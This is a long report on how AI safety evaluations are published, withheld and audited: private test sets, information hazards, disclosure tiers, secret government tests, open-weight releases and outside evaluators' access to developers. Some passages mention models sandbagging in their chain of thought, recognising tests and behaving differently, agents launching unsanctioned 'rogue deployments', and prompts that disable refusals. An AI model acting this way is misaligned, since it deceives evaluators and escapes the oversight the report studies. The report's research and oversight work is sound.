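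Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small private set. With 4,000 public questions instead of 400, the margin of error would shrink only from 9.7 points to 9.1. With 400 private questions instead of 100, it would shrink to 5.9.

This calculation assumes that the evaluator split the questions at random. If the evaluator kept the hardest questions private, an uncontaminated model would also score lower on them. The evaluator can check for this by running a model whose training ended before the questions came out, without web access. If that model scores 60% on the public set and 49% on the private one, most of the newer model's gap probably reflects the difference in difficulty.

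A small gap does not prove that a model hasn't trained on the test questions, either. In the MuSR experiment, training on copies of half the questions raised scores on both halves by about the same amount, so comparing the halves would not have revealed the training. This is another reason to run a second test by different authors, preferably in a different style. A model that does well on the first test and poorly on the second may have learned the first test's style, but the second test may also be harder.

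### What outsiders lose when a test is private

When questions are private, outsiders cannot reproduce a score or look for mistakes in the answer key. This is a serious loss, because even carefully reviewed tests can contain many mistakes. Three software engineers independently reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark. Many of the flawed problems had checks that rejected correct solutions.

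Flaws like these also increase the advantage a model gets from contamination, because a model that has memorized the original solution can pass a test that rejects an equally good program written from scratch.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which seemed less contaminated. It then audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks and estimated that about 30% were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. Frontier models' scores on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so many people may have been using a faulty test to measure progress.

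Any group with enough skilled engineers could have done the same audit, because the tasks were public. If a test is private, outsiders have to wait for the owner to find and admit errors.

### How to keep a test secret but checkable

One solution is a trusted custodian, an organisation that keeps the questions, runs the test and publishes the scores. The ARC Prize Foundation does this for ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, and reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 69.17% on the private version of ARC-AGI-2. A custodian could also let independent experts inspect a random sample of questions in confidence, which would give readers some idea of the test's quality without showing them the questions. If the experts checked 50 questions and found five wrong answers, the estimated error rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 21%.

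The custodian still has to bring the questions and the model together. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that does this in a sealed computing environment. The evaluator cannot see the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and Google cannot see the evaluator's questions. Cryptographic checks let both sides confirm that the environment is protecting their data. The pilot tested a Gemini Flash Lite model, with Singapore's AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons as partners.

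This is better than relying only on a contract, but Google supplied both the model and the computing service, so the evaluators still had to trust Google's technology. Using another company's computing service would make the arrangement more independent. Sealing the questions also does not correct a bad answer key, so the custodian would still need expert reviewers.

Another option is to replace some questions regularly and publish the old ones with their answers. Outsiders can then check past results, though only after a delay. Replacing questions is expensive when experts write them. The final questions in the Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $1,200 each, so replacing 100 might cost around $120,000. New questions may also be easier or harder than the old ones. Evaluators can correct for this by using some of the same private questions in both versions, or by running older models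 on the new version if those models are still available.

Evaluators can also release part of a test from the start. CAISI suggests sharing the records of a representative subset of tasks, which would let outsiders see how the evaluator ran and marked those tasks. The subset should be random, since an evaluator who chooses the best questions will make the whole test look better than it is. Solutions need more care, and CAISI suggests that test developers could share them only on request.

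Releasing a random 20% of the questions would suit many tests. With a test of 500 questions, outsiders could examine 100, and the evaluator would still have 400 private ones for a fairly precise score. But questions that could help someone build a weapon may remain too dangerous to publish even after the evaluator retires them, so a confidential review by independent experts may be the only possible outside check.

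## What should evaluators publish, and what should they withhold?

Evaluators keep some questions private so that models cannot learn the answers. They also withhold material that could help someone cause harm, which can include much more than the questions. An attacker might learn something from a threat description, a trick for getting past a model's refusals, or even a list of the models tested. But outsiders often need the same details to judge whether the evaluation was any good.

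### How can true information be dangerous?

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information, either because the information itself does harm or because it enables someone to do harm. He lists several forms. Specific data, such as the blueprint for a weapon, can be dangerous. A general idea can be enough for a skilled person who can work out the details. Even showing that something is possible can help people who want to copy it, because they then know that the effort can succeed.

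An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards information that is already public. Suppose a town has 2,000 houses, and a newspaper prints the addresses of the ten with broken back doors. Anyone could have found those doors by walking around, but now a burglar doesn't have to look. Safety evaluators produce similar lists, because their job is to find the worst weaknesses. Bostrom points out that the more defenders concentrate on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

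Secrecy can attract attention too. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. A conspicuous gap in an evaluator's report may also draw attention to what was withheld.

### When is there a good case for withholding?

The argument for withholding part of an evaluation has three premises:

1. The material adds something to what people can already get.
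2. Someone able and willing to misuse it would come across it.
3. The expected harm is greater than the benefit to checking and defence.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) break these questions down further. An expert attacker may be able to discover the material alone, and a beginner may be unable to use it, so publication most helps attackers in between, who can apply the knowledge but could not have found it. Defenders benefit only if a fix exists and they can spread it at a reasonable cost.

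Flaws are much easier to fix in some fields than in others. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically, so publishing a flaw after warning the company tends to make people safer. But some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and locks can be hard to fix too. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness probably brings smaller security benefits in AI than in computer security, from which AI researchers had borrowed many of their arguments.

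Whether to publish a flaw depends heavily on whether publication leads to a fix. Suppose that publishing a flaw in a shop's alarm raises the chance of a £100,000 burglary by two percentage points, an expected loss of £2,000. The researcher should publish if that leads the manufacturer to make repairs that prevent £5,000 of expected losses, but not if no repair is possible and publication only helps the shopkeeper avoid £500 of losses by being more careful. Nobody has reliable figures like these for a biological attack, so evaluators have to use judgement, and what they should publish varies with the kind of material.

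Evaluators have good reason to withhold datasets of expert-written questions and answers about dangerous laboratory work. Good test questions have answers that are hard to find online, so publishing those answers would make dangerous information easier to get. An attacker could study them or use them to train a model. Publication would help outsiders find mistakes in the answer key, but vetted experts can do some of that checking privately.

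An attack method, such as a prompt that stops a model from refusing, may need no skill to use, so the case for withholding it is very strong at first. That case weakens once the developer has fixed the problem. Other developers can then learn from the method, although it may still work on their models if they have not fixed the problem too.

A threat description is harder to judge. Each fact in it may already be public, so the danger lies mostly in which facts are selected. But readers need some account of the threat to see whether the test is relevant. Evaluators can usually describe the kind of attacker and the kind of help they tested for, and leave out the detailed steps of an attack.

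There is usually no good reason to withhold a headline score. An attacker who reads that a model scored 61% on laboratory troubleshooting learns nothing about how to do the work. They may learn which model to use, which matters if that model has weak safeguards, but they can also find this out by trying several models. The score may be the most useful number in the evaluation for the public and governments.

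Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers deciding whether to withhold material ask what they would want the whole field to do. They reject the argument that an individual researcher can publish it because somebody else soon will. If 20 groups each hold one piece of a dangerous method, every group can truthfully say that its own piece adds little.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts 18 kinds of information by who should see them. It reflects discussions among the Forum's member companies and applies only to biology. Its basic rule is that evaluators should share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so will not create an information or attention hazard.

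The public tier includes the research question, the general field, an outline of the method, the participants' backgrounds, the main findings and the study's limitations. Evaluators who use a public benchmark should report the method and results in full. For any benchmark, evaluators should publish one example question after removing hazardous details such as the name of a virus.

The trusted-network tier is for government agencies, vetted researchers, other developers and similar groups. It covers complete threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and the techniques testers used to raise the model's performance. The private tier covers specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private datasets. This information should go only to people who need it for a decision, such as the developer or national security officials. The Forum suggests that evaluators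 could share a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

The Forum marks eight of the 18 items as dependent on the result. For example, evaluators should normally name the models they tested, but not if this would direct attackers to a model with a serious weakness. If a model crosses a danger threshold, they might publish only the overall level of risk. Some experts want more openness than usual when a developer claims its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the evidence.

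These rules make sense for a single report but can mislead someone who reads many. Readers will see plenty of detail about reassuring results and very little about alarming ones, so they'll find it hardest to check the cases that matter most. Omissions may also reveal the results they were meant to hide. If an evaluator is known to have tested five models and names the four that did well, readers can work out which one did badly. Evaluators could reduce both problems by deciding before the test what they will publish for each possible result, and by using the same report format for all of them.

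The Forum also gives conflicting advice about whether to name a model already on the market when it has a serious weakness. In one place, it recommends naming the model despite the hazard, because outside security experts can then help. In another, it recommends against publicly identifying any model with a weakness that could greatly increase biological risk.

How much to publish about elicitation is also unsettled. Readers need to know how hard the testers tried, but a good description of a successful attempt also shows others how to make a model more dangerous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly treats methods that bring out more dangerous abilities as more sensitive than methods that only test for them. According to the Forum, many experts favoured publishing details of elicitation, but not enough agreed to put them in the public tier. Its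 compromise is to publish the hours spent and general principles, such as whether the model had tools.

Somebody in a trusted network may still leak the material. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) recommends that government institutes share test software and evaluation standards with each other by default, but decide case by case on detailed methods, partly because a leak could show attackers how to bring out a model's dangerous abilities.

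The size of the network therefore matters. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a document and a 10% chance of spotting a particular mistake in it. With 10 recipients, the chance of a leak is about 10% and the chance that someone finds the mistake is about 65%. With 50 recipients, these rise to about 39% and 99%. The calculation assumes that recipients act independently, but experts with similar training may all miss the same mistake, which is a reason to choose reviewers from different backgrounds instead of just adding more.

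### Canada's default of openness

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, by contrast, thinks evaluators should maximise transparency by default. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026 by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a government department, presents this view. Under the guidance, which covers all kinds of evaluation, evaluators should report at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations, and any conflicts of interest.

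The Canadian guidance then allows "selective disclosure". Its three main examples of what to hold back are datasets with dangerous content, findings that would help people attack a model, and questions that future models might learn. When evaluators withhold a dataset, they should still explain how they created and checked it, and perhaps supply invented examples. Like the Forum, the Canadian institute treats the public, trusted organisations and the developer as separate audiences. The developer may need full details of a weakness to fix it.

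In practice, the two approaches agree about the most dangerous material and differ mainly about uncertain cases. An evaluator following the Forum would keep a doubtful item within a trusted network, while one following the Canadian guidance would publish it unless there was a specific reason not to.

They also differ on how risk should affect disclosure. The Forum lets evaluators publish less when a result is alarming. The Canadian institute wants disclosure to be proportionate to a system's potential impact and risk, which suggests that the public should learn more about riskier systems, except for details that would help an attacker. The Forum also accepts commercial secrecy as a reason to keep training data private, while the Canadian institute does not list it among its reasons for withholding information.

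### One benchmark under both sets of rules

Suppose a university writes 300 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, 240 about baker's yeast and 60 about an organism that can make people seriously ill. The university tests one model, which answers 183 (61%) correctly. During the test, a researcher finds a wording that stops the model from refusing.

| Item | Frontier Model Forum | Canadian institute |
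|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test and general field | public | public |
| The 60 questions on the dangerous organism | private | withheld, except from vetted people with a legitimate need |
| The 240 yeast questions | private, if the university keeps the dataset private | partly public, with a large share held back from future models |
| One sample question | public, with hazardous details removed | public, or replaced by an invented example |
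| Full marking guide | trusted networks | public, except for dangerous content |
| Techniques used to raise the score | trusted networks, with only the general approach public | public, except for anything that would help misuse |
| Detailed threat model | trusted networks, or private if the possible harm is very great | general risk public, details that help attackers withheld |
| The score of 61% | usually public | public, with a confidence interval |
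| The words that stop refusals | private until fixed, or for a set time | developer and trusted public bodies only |
| The university's ties to the developer | not on the list | public |

Neither document covers every item exactly, so some of these entries are interpretations. The yeast questions are harmless, so contamination is the only strong reason to keep them private. The university could publish a random 48 of them (20%) so that any biologist could check them for mistakes. It could also report separate scores for the yeast questions and the dangerous ones, since a model that does well on yeast may know much less about the other organism.

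Whether to publish the marking guide is harder to decide. The part covering the yeast questions would let outsiders see whether the university gave credit for vague answers, at almost no risk. The part covering the other 60 questions would contain the answers, so publishing it would defeat the purpose of hiding the questions. The university can split the guide and publish only the first part, which neither set of rules prevents. Many disagreements about whether to publish "the benchmark" or "the method" are easier to resolve when evaluators divide the material this way.

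The 61% score needs its confidence interval, about 55% to 67%, which gives an attacker nothing useful.

### What secrecy costs

The most practical reason to publish is that other people find mistakes, as OpenAI did in the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. Publishing also lets others repeat a test with a different model or better elicitation, and saves them from building a similar test from scratch.

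However, publishing material doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. The sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, and one person did all the coding. Only one of the ten papers met the study's standard for transparency, so a lack of published material may partly explain the lack of checks. Someone also has to pay for replication and give researchers credit for doing it.

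Active Site's laboratory trial of novices shows how much an evaluator can safely disclose. The Forum's tiers would keep the detailed methods of uplift studies private or within trusted networks. Active Site nevertheless published its design, results and analysis code, after taking advice on whether this was safe. SecureBio and RAND staff could then re-examine a published figure, though their correction also relied on more sensitive records.

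Defenders also have a claim to information. A hospital can't prepare for AI-assisted break-ins without knowing what current models can do, but it rarely needs the attack method. Most hospitals would get more use from a statement that models can now take over a weakly defended network unaided, with advice on which protections stopped them, than from a full record of the attack. The people who write those protections do need the details, and evaluators can share them through a trusted group.

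Paul Christiano, who helped start the group that became METR, made a broader case for openness in 2023. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he argues that evaluators should publish their tasks, results and impressions of what models do well and badly. Developers who underestimate their models will take too few precautions, and governments respond largely to what they know AI can do. Even a careful developer could go wrong by assuming, for example, that a model can't tell a test from real use. His "wild guess" is that the benefits of sharing such information are 5 to 10 times as large as the downsides.

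The main drawback he considers is that good information about AI might speed up its development. One of his replies is that the people pushing progress forward already know the models well, so publication mostly informs outsiders. Another is that faster progress now uses up easy improvements and so slows progress later. He guesses that speeding up AI by one day now, through better agents, would slow it by half a day later, and that a day of safety work will be worth about twice as much when AI is very powerful. On those figures, the gain and the loss cancel out (0.5 × 2 = 1). He accepts that the later slowdown could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9 days, so the overall effect could range from losing the equivalent of one present day of safety work to gaining 0.8.

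Such rough numbers can't settle the question. Christiano was also concerned mainly with AI systems taking control from people, rather than people misusing them. His argument is a good reason to publish scores, harmless tasks and descriptions of a model's strengths, but it doesn't justify publishing dangerous biological information or working attack methods. At the time, METR was more cautious than he wanted. Its 2023 account of tests on GPT-4 and Claude left out transcripts and details of the agents.

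### Secret government tests

Governments have stronger reasons for secrecy than most evaluators, because their tests may reveal what their spies and security services know. In June 2026, the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told US agencies to create a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Participating developers are then asked to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it.

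The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it a month later (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). More than two dozen organisations from the left and right called for its release (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy went to court to enforce its request for information (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). It reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

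The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, accepts that the government should hide details that would help with a cyberattack. It sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. Unless these are public, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed or failed because of its safety or because of its developer's relationship with the government.

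The risk that a developer could tune its model to score just below the threshold is a weak reason to withhold the criteria from everyone else if developers already know them. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that big companies had read the rules, while open-source developers had largely been left out. This kind of secrecy puts smaller competitors at a disadvantage and does little to stop the largest companies from tuning their models.

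A secret test can still find a dangerous flaw and lead a developer to fix it, so the Cato Institute goes too far when it concludes that a framework this opaque is worse than none. But secret tests can't do much to build public trust. A government body can reveal more, as the UK's AISI did when it named the models in its cyber simulations and published their success rates.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses more on the risk of mistakes. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to notice an error. The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres, which already have secure buildings and suitable staff, as assessors. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, but they work for the Defense Department, so they would be more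 independent of the companies than of the government. The Federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

### Hazard or embarrassment?

A developer might describe a result as too dangerous to publish when it is only embarrassing. Suppose a company has told customers that its model refuses dangerous requests, and a test finds that it answers 30% of them. Publishing that figure might draw some attackers to the model, but it would also damage the company's reputation. Outsiders who haven't seen the result can't tell whether the company withheld it to prevent attacks or to protect its reputation.

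Bostrom includes an "embarrassment hazard" in his list of information hazards, so the word "hazard" alone doesn't show that the public is in danger. A developer should have to say who could misuse the information, how they could do so, and why removing the dangerous details would not be enough. In this example, the company could publish the 30% figure and keep the successful prompts private.

Navaie warns that an exception for information hazards can become "a cover for selective opacity" and proposes a procedure to prevent this. A small committee, including someone unconnected with the study, would have to record:

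- who might misuse the material, and how
- how likely and how serious the harm would be
- whether redaction or limited access would be enough
- how widely the evaluator may share the material
- when to reconsider the decision

A public log would then state what kind of material the evaluator had withheld and when the committee would look at it again. Committee members would sign the log by name. Anyone could challenge the restriction, and at least half of its reviewers would have to be new.

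The procedure would make a false excuse harder to maintain, but it has weaknesses. The lead researcher sits on the committee, and in some cases a company could use its own safety staff instead of an outside specialist. A log entry might also draw attention to the hidden material, so it would need careful wording. For small studies of low-risk abilities, the paperwork might be a bigger problem than the secrecy. The procedure seems most worthwhile when a developer relies on hidden evidence to justify releasing a model.

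There are also easier checks, such as having an independent body vouch for the withheld details, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an even smaller step for outside reviewers who work within a company. The contract can let the company block publication of their findings but require it to disclose the review's existence, purpose and dates. Readers would then at least know that findings exist and could ask why they were withheld, and a company that repeatedly blocked findings would have to explain why.

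### When anyone can download the model

Anyone can download and modify the weights of an open-weight model. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) acknowledge that such models support research and give more people access to powerful tools. But a developer can't recall the weights after release, and users can remove the safeguards with further training.

This undermines the usual reason for hiding an attack method until someone fixes it. A developer can change the filters for every user at once if the model runs only on the company's servers, but a fix to an open-weight model protects only people who download the new version. If an evaluator followed the Forum's suggestion and published the method after 12 months, it would still work on every old copy.

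Hiding the method may not achieve much either. People have published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models, so one more way around refusals may add little to what an attacker already has. Anyone with suitable computers can also test the model, so withholding a score mostly keeps it from the public and officials. But publishing a new way to give the model dangerous abilities it lacked would help attackers, and no one could undo the damage afterward.

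Disclosure matters most before an open-weight model is released. A developer that wrongly decides a closed model is safe can restrict it later, but it can't do this once the weights are public. It therefore needs better evidence before releasing them, and should let outsiders examine that evidence first. The argument for extra openness about claims that a model lacks an ability is strongest for open-weight models, because safeguards offer so little protection after release.

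OpenAI's 2025 release of its open-weight model gpt-oss shows what useful evidence might look like. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. On one written biology test, the normal version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the human experts. A report with only the first score would have been accurate but of little use in deciding whether to release the weights.

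The researchers also compared gpt-oss with models that were already available. Even after the extra training, it was generally weaker than OpenAI's o3. On SecureBio's biology tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with web access. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The researchers published their general approach and results but not the retrained model, reasoning that such high-level information would do little to help attackers.

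Comparing a new model with existing ones is a sensible way to judge whether it adds risk, but small increases can accumulate. If five developers each release a model that scores 4 points higher than the last, each can call the added risk small, although the total gain is 20 points. Evaluators can guard against this by also publishing a comparison with a fixed standard, such as human experts' scores. The retrained gpt-oss, for example, still fell short of experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, which is more informative than its narrow lead over a competitor.

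With open weights, evaluators can run the model on their own computers, so they don't have to send private questions to the developer. Vetted experts elsewhere can repeat the test on exactly the same model, even years later, without asking the developer's permission.

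## How much access do outside evaluators get, and on what terms?

Most of the strongest models run only on their developers' computers, so an outside evaluator can do only what the developer permits. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they get. Too little of one can make the others less useful. An evaluator who has two days and can inspect every number in a model may learn less than one who has a month and can only ask it questions.

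### From a chat window to the model's weights

Researchers with no special arrangement test the public product. They can find dangerous answers that an ordinary user might get, and they add almost no security risk because they have no more access than the public. But they test too late to influence the release, and the model's refusals may hide what it could do without them. Limits on the number of requests also cause researchers to miss rare problems. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 200, a researcher limited to 100 runs has about a 61% chance of never seeing it (0.995¹⁰⁰).

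Evaluators with black-box access before release can send prompts and read replies but can't look inside the model. The developer can switch off its filters and supply a version that doesn't refuse. It can also show evaluators the raw chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. This can help them distinguish a model that tries to solve a chemistry problem and fails from one that writes that it should avoid looking too capable, since both get a score of zero.

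The main danger at this level is misuse. A dishonest evaluator could use a model without refusals to plan a cyberattack, and so could anyone who stole the evaluator's login. METR (2026) disclosed that in March someone stole one of its API keys (a password that lets a program use a model) and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through an opening METR had accidentally left. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. The key stolen in March worked only for public models, and losing a key to an unreleased model without refusals would have been much more serious.

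With grey-box access, evaluators also see some of the numbers inside the model, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. If a model would choose the right option on a multiple-choice question 30% of the time, an evaluator who asks 20 times gets an estimate with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, while one who can read the probabilities sees the 30% at once. The gain is larger for rare events. If the chance that a model begins its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" is one in 10,000, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times will miss it about 90% of the time. An evaluator with the probabilities can see that chance immediately, but still has to generate the rest of the reply to learn whether it would be useful to the person asking. The probabilities can also help someone work out the model's size and other details of its design, which a competitor would like to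 know.

White-box access is full access to the model, including the freedom to train it further. It reveals abilities that prompting can't, as OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss showed. The risk is that someone steals or tampers with the weights. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers let evaluators run approved operations through a controlled interface without holding the weights.

### Documents, staff and time

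Some mistakes are in the company's reasoning, where testing the model would not find them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and based its argument partly on a survey of people who used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument using non-public material and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also thought the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

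METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material its reviewers had from an earlier review: five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of a report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For a 2025 pilot, METR also interviewed key employees. Interviews can show whether staff carried out a check that a document requires. But an evaluator who works with several companies may unintentionally carry one company's methods to another, and what evaluators remember is harder to control than what they can download.

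Evaluators who work inside a company can also watch a model before it is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version miss dangers that arise while staff use a model internally, and can't show how well the company's procedures work. A model may also recognise the test and behave differently. Apollo Research cites the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development than outside testing usually does. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the example supports it, since an evaluator who first saw the model shortly before release would have arrived after the attack.

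Companies in other industries already let auditors see sensitive material. They issue accounts that expire, show auditors only the files they need, log what auditors open, and make them read the most sensitive papers in a supervised room. These precautions take staff time, which is one reason developers give outside evaluators little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. If an evaluator's software breaks and takes two days to fix, a week may leave time for only one proper run. With more than 20 business days, testers could design new tests in response to what they find, but waiting that long could delay the release.

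Charnock and colleagues propose matching access to the size of the change in a model. Black-box access with little information might be enough for a minor update, while a significant jump in ability would call for grey-box access and substantial information. White-box access and comprehensive information would be for the biggest advances, or for cases where the release depends on the result. These terms are useful for contracts, but the scheme is partly circular, because until the evaluation is done, people often have only the developer's estimate of how big the jump was.

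### How can evaluators keep their own tests private?

Evaluators also need to keep their questions secret, because a developer that sees them may use them in training. Running tests on the developer's servers already carries that risk, and working in its offices increases it, because the evaluator may also be using the developer's laptops and network. Evaluators should assume that the company could read any question they run there, and should keep some questions unseen for testing later models.

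Putting the weights on the evaluator's computers would protect the questions but expose the model. The sealed environment that Google DeepMind piloted would protect both, and it suits automatic tests. But Charnock and colleagues note that such tools must become more efficient and less burdensome before developers can rely on them at scale. Sealed environments also don't help an evaluator who needs to read a memo or talk to an engineer.

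### METR's exercise with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents at work inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It assessed each company's internal use of AI instead of one model about to go on sale, and it designed the exercise so that it could repeat it regularly. The exercise had five steps:

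1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going.
2. METR tested the models and combined the results with public evidence and what the companies had told it.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
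4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and could have the rest removed or made anonymous.
5. METR wrote the public report, and sent the companies a draft a week before publication.

The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. They could comment on the draft, and METR made small corrections and additions in response. METR therefore had more independence than under some earlier agreements, which required a company's approval to publish.

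METR said in a short statement at the top of its report that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. But METR noted a redaction only if it considered the material highly relevant to the risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. The companies also removed "interesting pieces of color" that supported the main claims, and METR did not mark each removal. If a company cut a vivid example of an agent misbehaving and METR had three other examples of the same thing, its conclusion would stand, but the report would be blander and readers would not know why.

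A company could also withdraw without any announcement at any point before it approved the use of its information. The four companies named are therefore the ones that stayed to the end, and readers can't tell whether any others joined and withdrew. This option may well have persuaded cautious companies to take part in something new. If it remains in later rounds, a company with bad results could withdraw unnoticed when the public most needs to hear about it.

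METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its choices. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Readers can therefore learn about the industry from the report, but it is little help in judging which company is the most careful.

In November, METR disclosed much heavier redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a disclosure that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some of the omissions hard to describe without revealing what had been left out.

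Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing unwelcome conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as that report, agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the two documents know what METR thinks and roughly how much information they are missing, but they still have to take much of the argument on trust.

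### What the autumn 2026 contracts allow

Anthropic's agreement with METR gives six METR employees company equipment, desks and internal tools. 春夏冬 (2026) explains in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three levels. At the lowest, the company chooses what to share for a narrow investigation and must approve publication. In the middle, evaluators learn more and can publish without approval. The company can require them to remove certain kinds of information, but they may say publicly whether they think the removal was justified. The top level, which only METR has reached, has similar publication rights and adds access resembling an employee's.

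In November, OpenAI made agreements with four evaluators, each for a different investigation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the other two. A dash in the table marks a term that is unclear.

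| Developer and evaluator | Scope | Access | Publication | Redaction | Delay | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | risks, incidents and safety practices | close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic has no veto | set categories, with Anthropic deciding what fits them | – | METR may use its own money for part of the trial |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | more limited than METR's | more limited than METR's | allowed in an earlier review | – | – |
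| Anthropic and Accenture | red teaming, alignment and safeguards | more limited than METR's so far | more limited than METR's so far | – | – | Anthropic pays |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff, for four months | two public reports | confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request one | – |
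| OpenAI and Goodfire | monitoring and debugging of training | model internals | mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings | confidential information | OpenAI can request one | – |
| OpenAI and METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | versions of the model from that run, with training and monitoring records | independent | confidential information | OpenAI can request one | – |
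| OpenAI and Transluce | quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | a handful of models, selected tests and past records, for six weeks | public report, without results on internal-only models | intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI sees the report first | none, but OpenAI covers computing costs |

METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest. It excludes customers' data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, the model's architecture. Anthropic says it withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with its competitors, so a leak would be damaging, and because the architecture seldom matters for judging risk. It says it will share architectural details when they do matter. It also separates the six METR staff members from their colleagues.

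According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the categories for redaction are fixed in advance, but Anthropic judges whether a passage belongs in one. This is the weak point, and it makes METR's right to comment on redactions essential. If a company can remove a paragraph and also forbid anyone to mention the removal, readers can't tell that anything is missing. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, so the narrow categories evidently don't apply to all of METR's work there.

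SecureBio's work shows how much an evaluator can do with a lower level of access. For an earlier review of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment, it received the unredacted report and 110 pages of additional material. It sent more than 70 further questions over two months, which Anthropic answered. An evaluator with a company laptop might have found more, but this review went far beyond what a week with an unreleased model allows.

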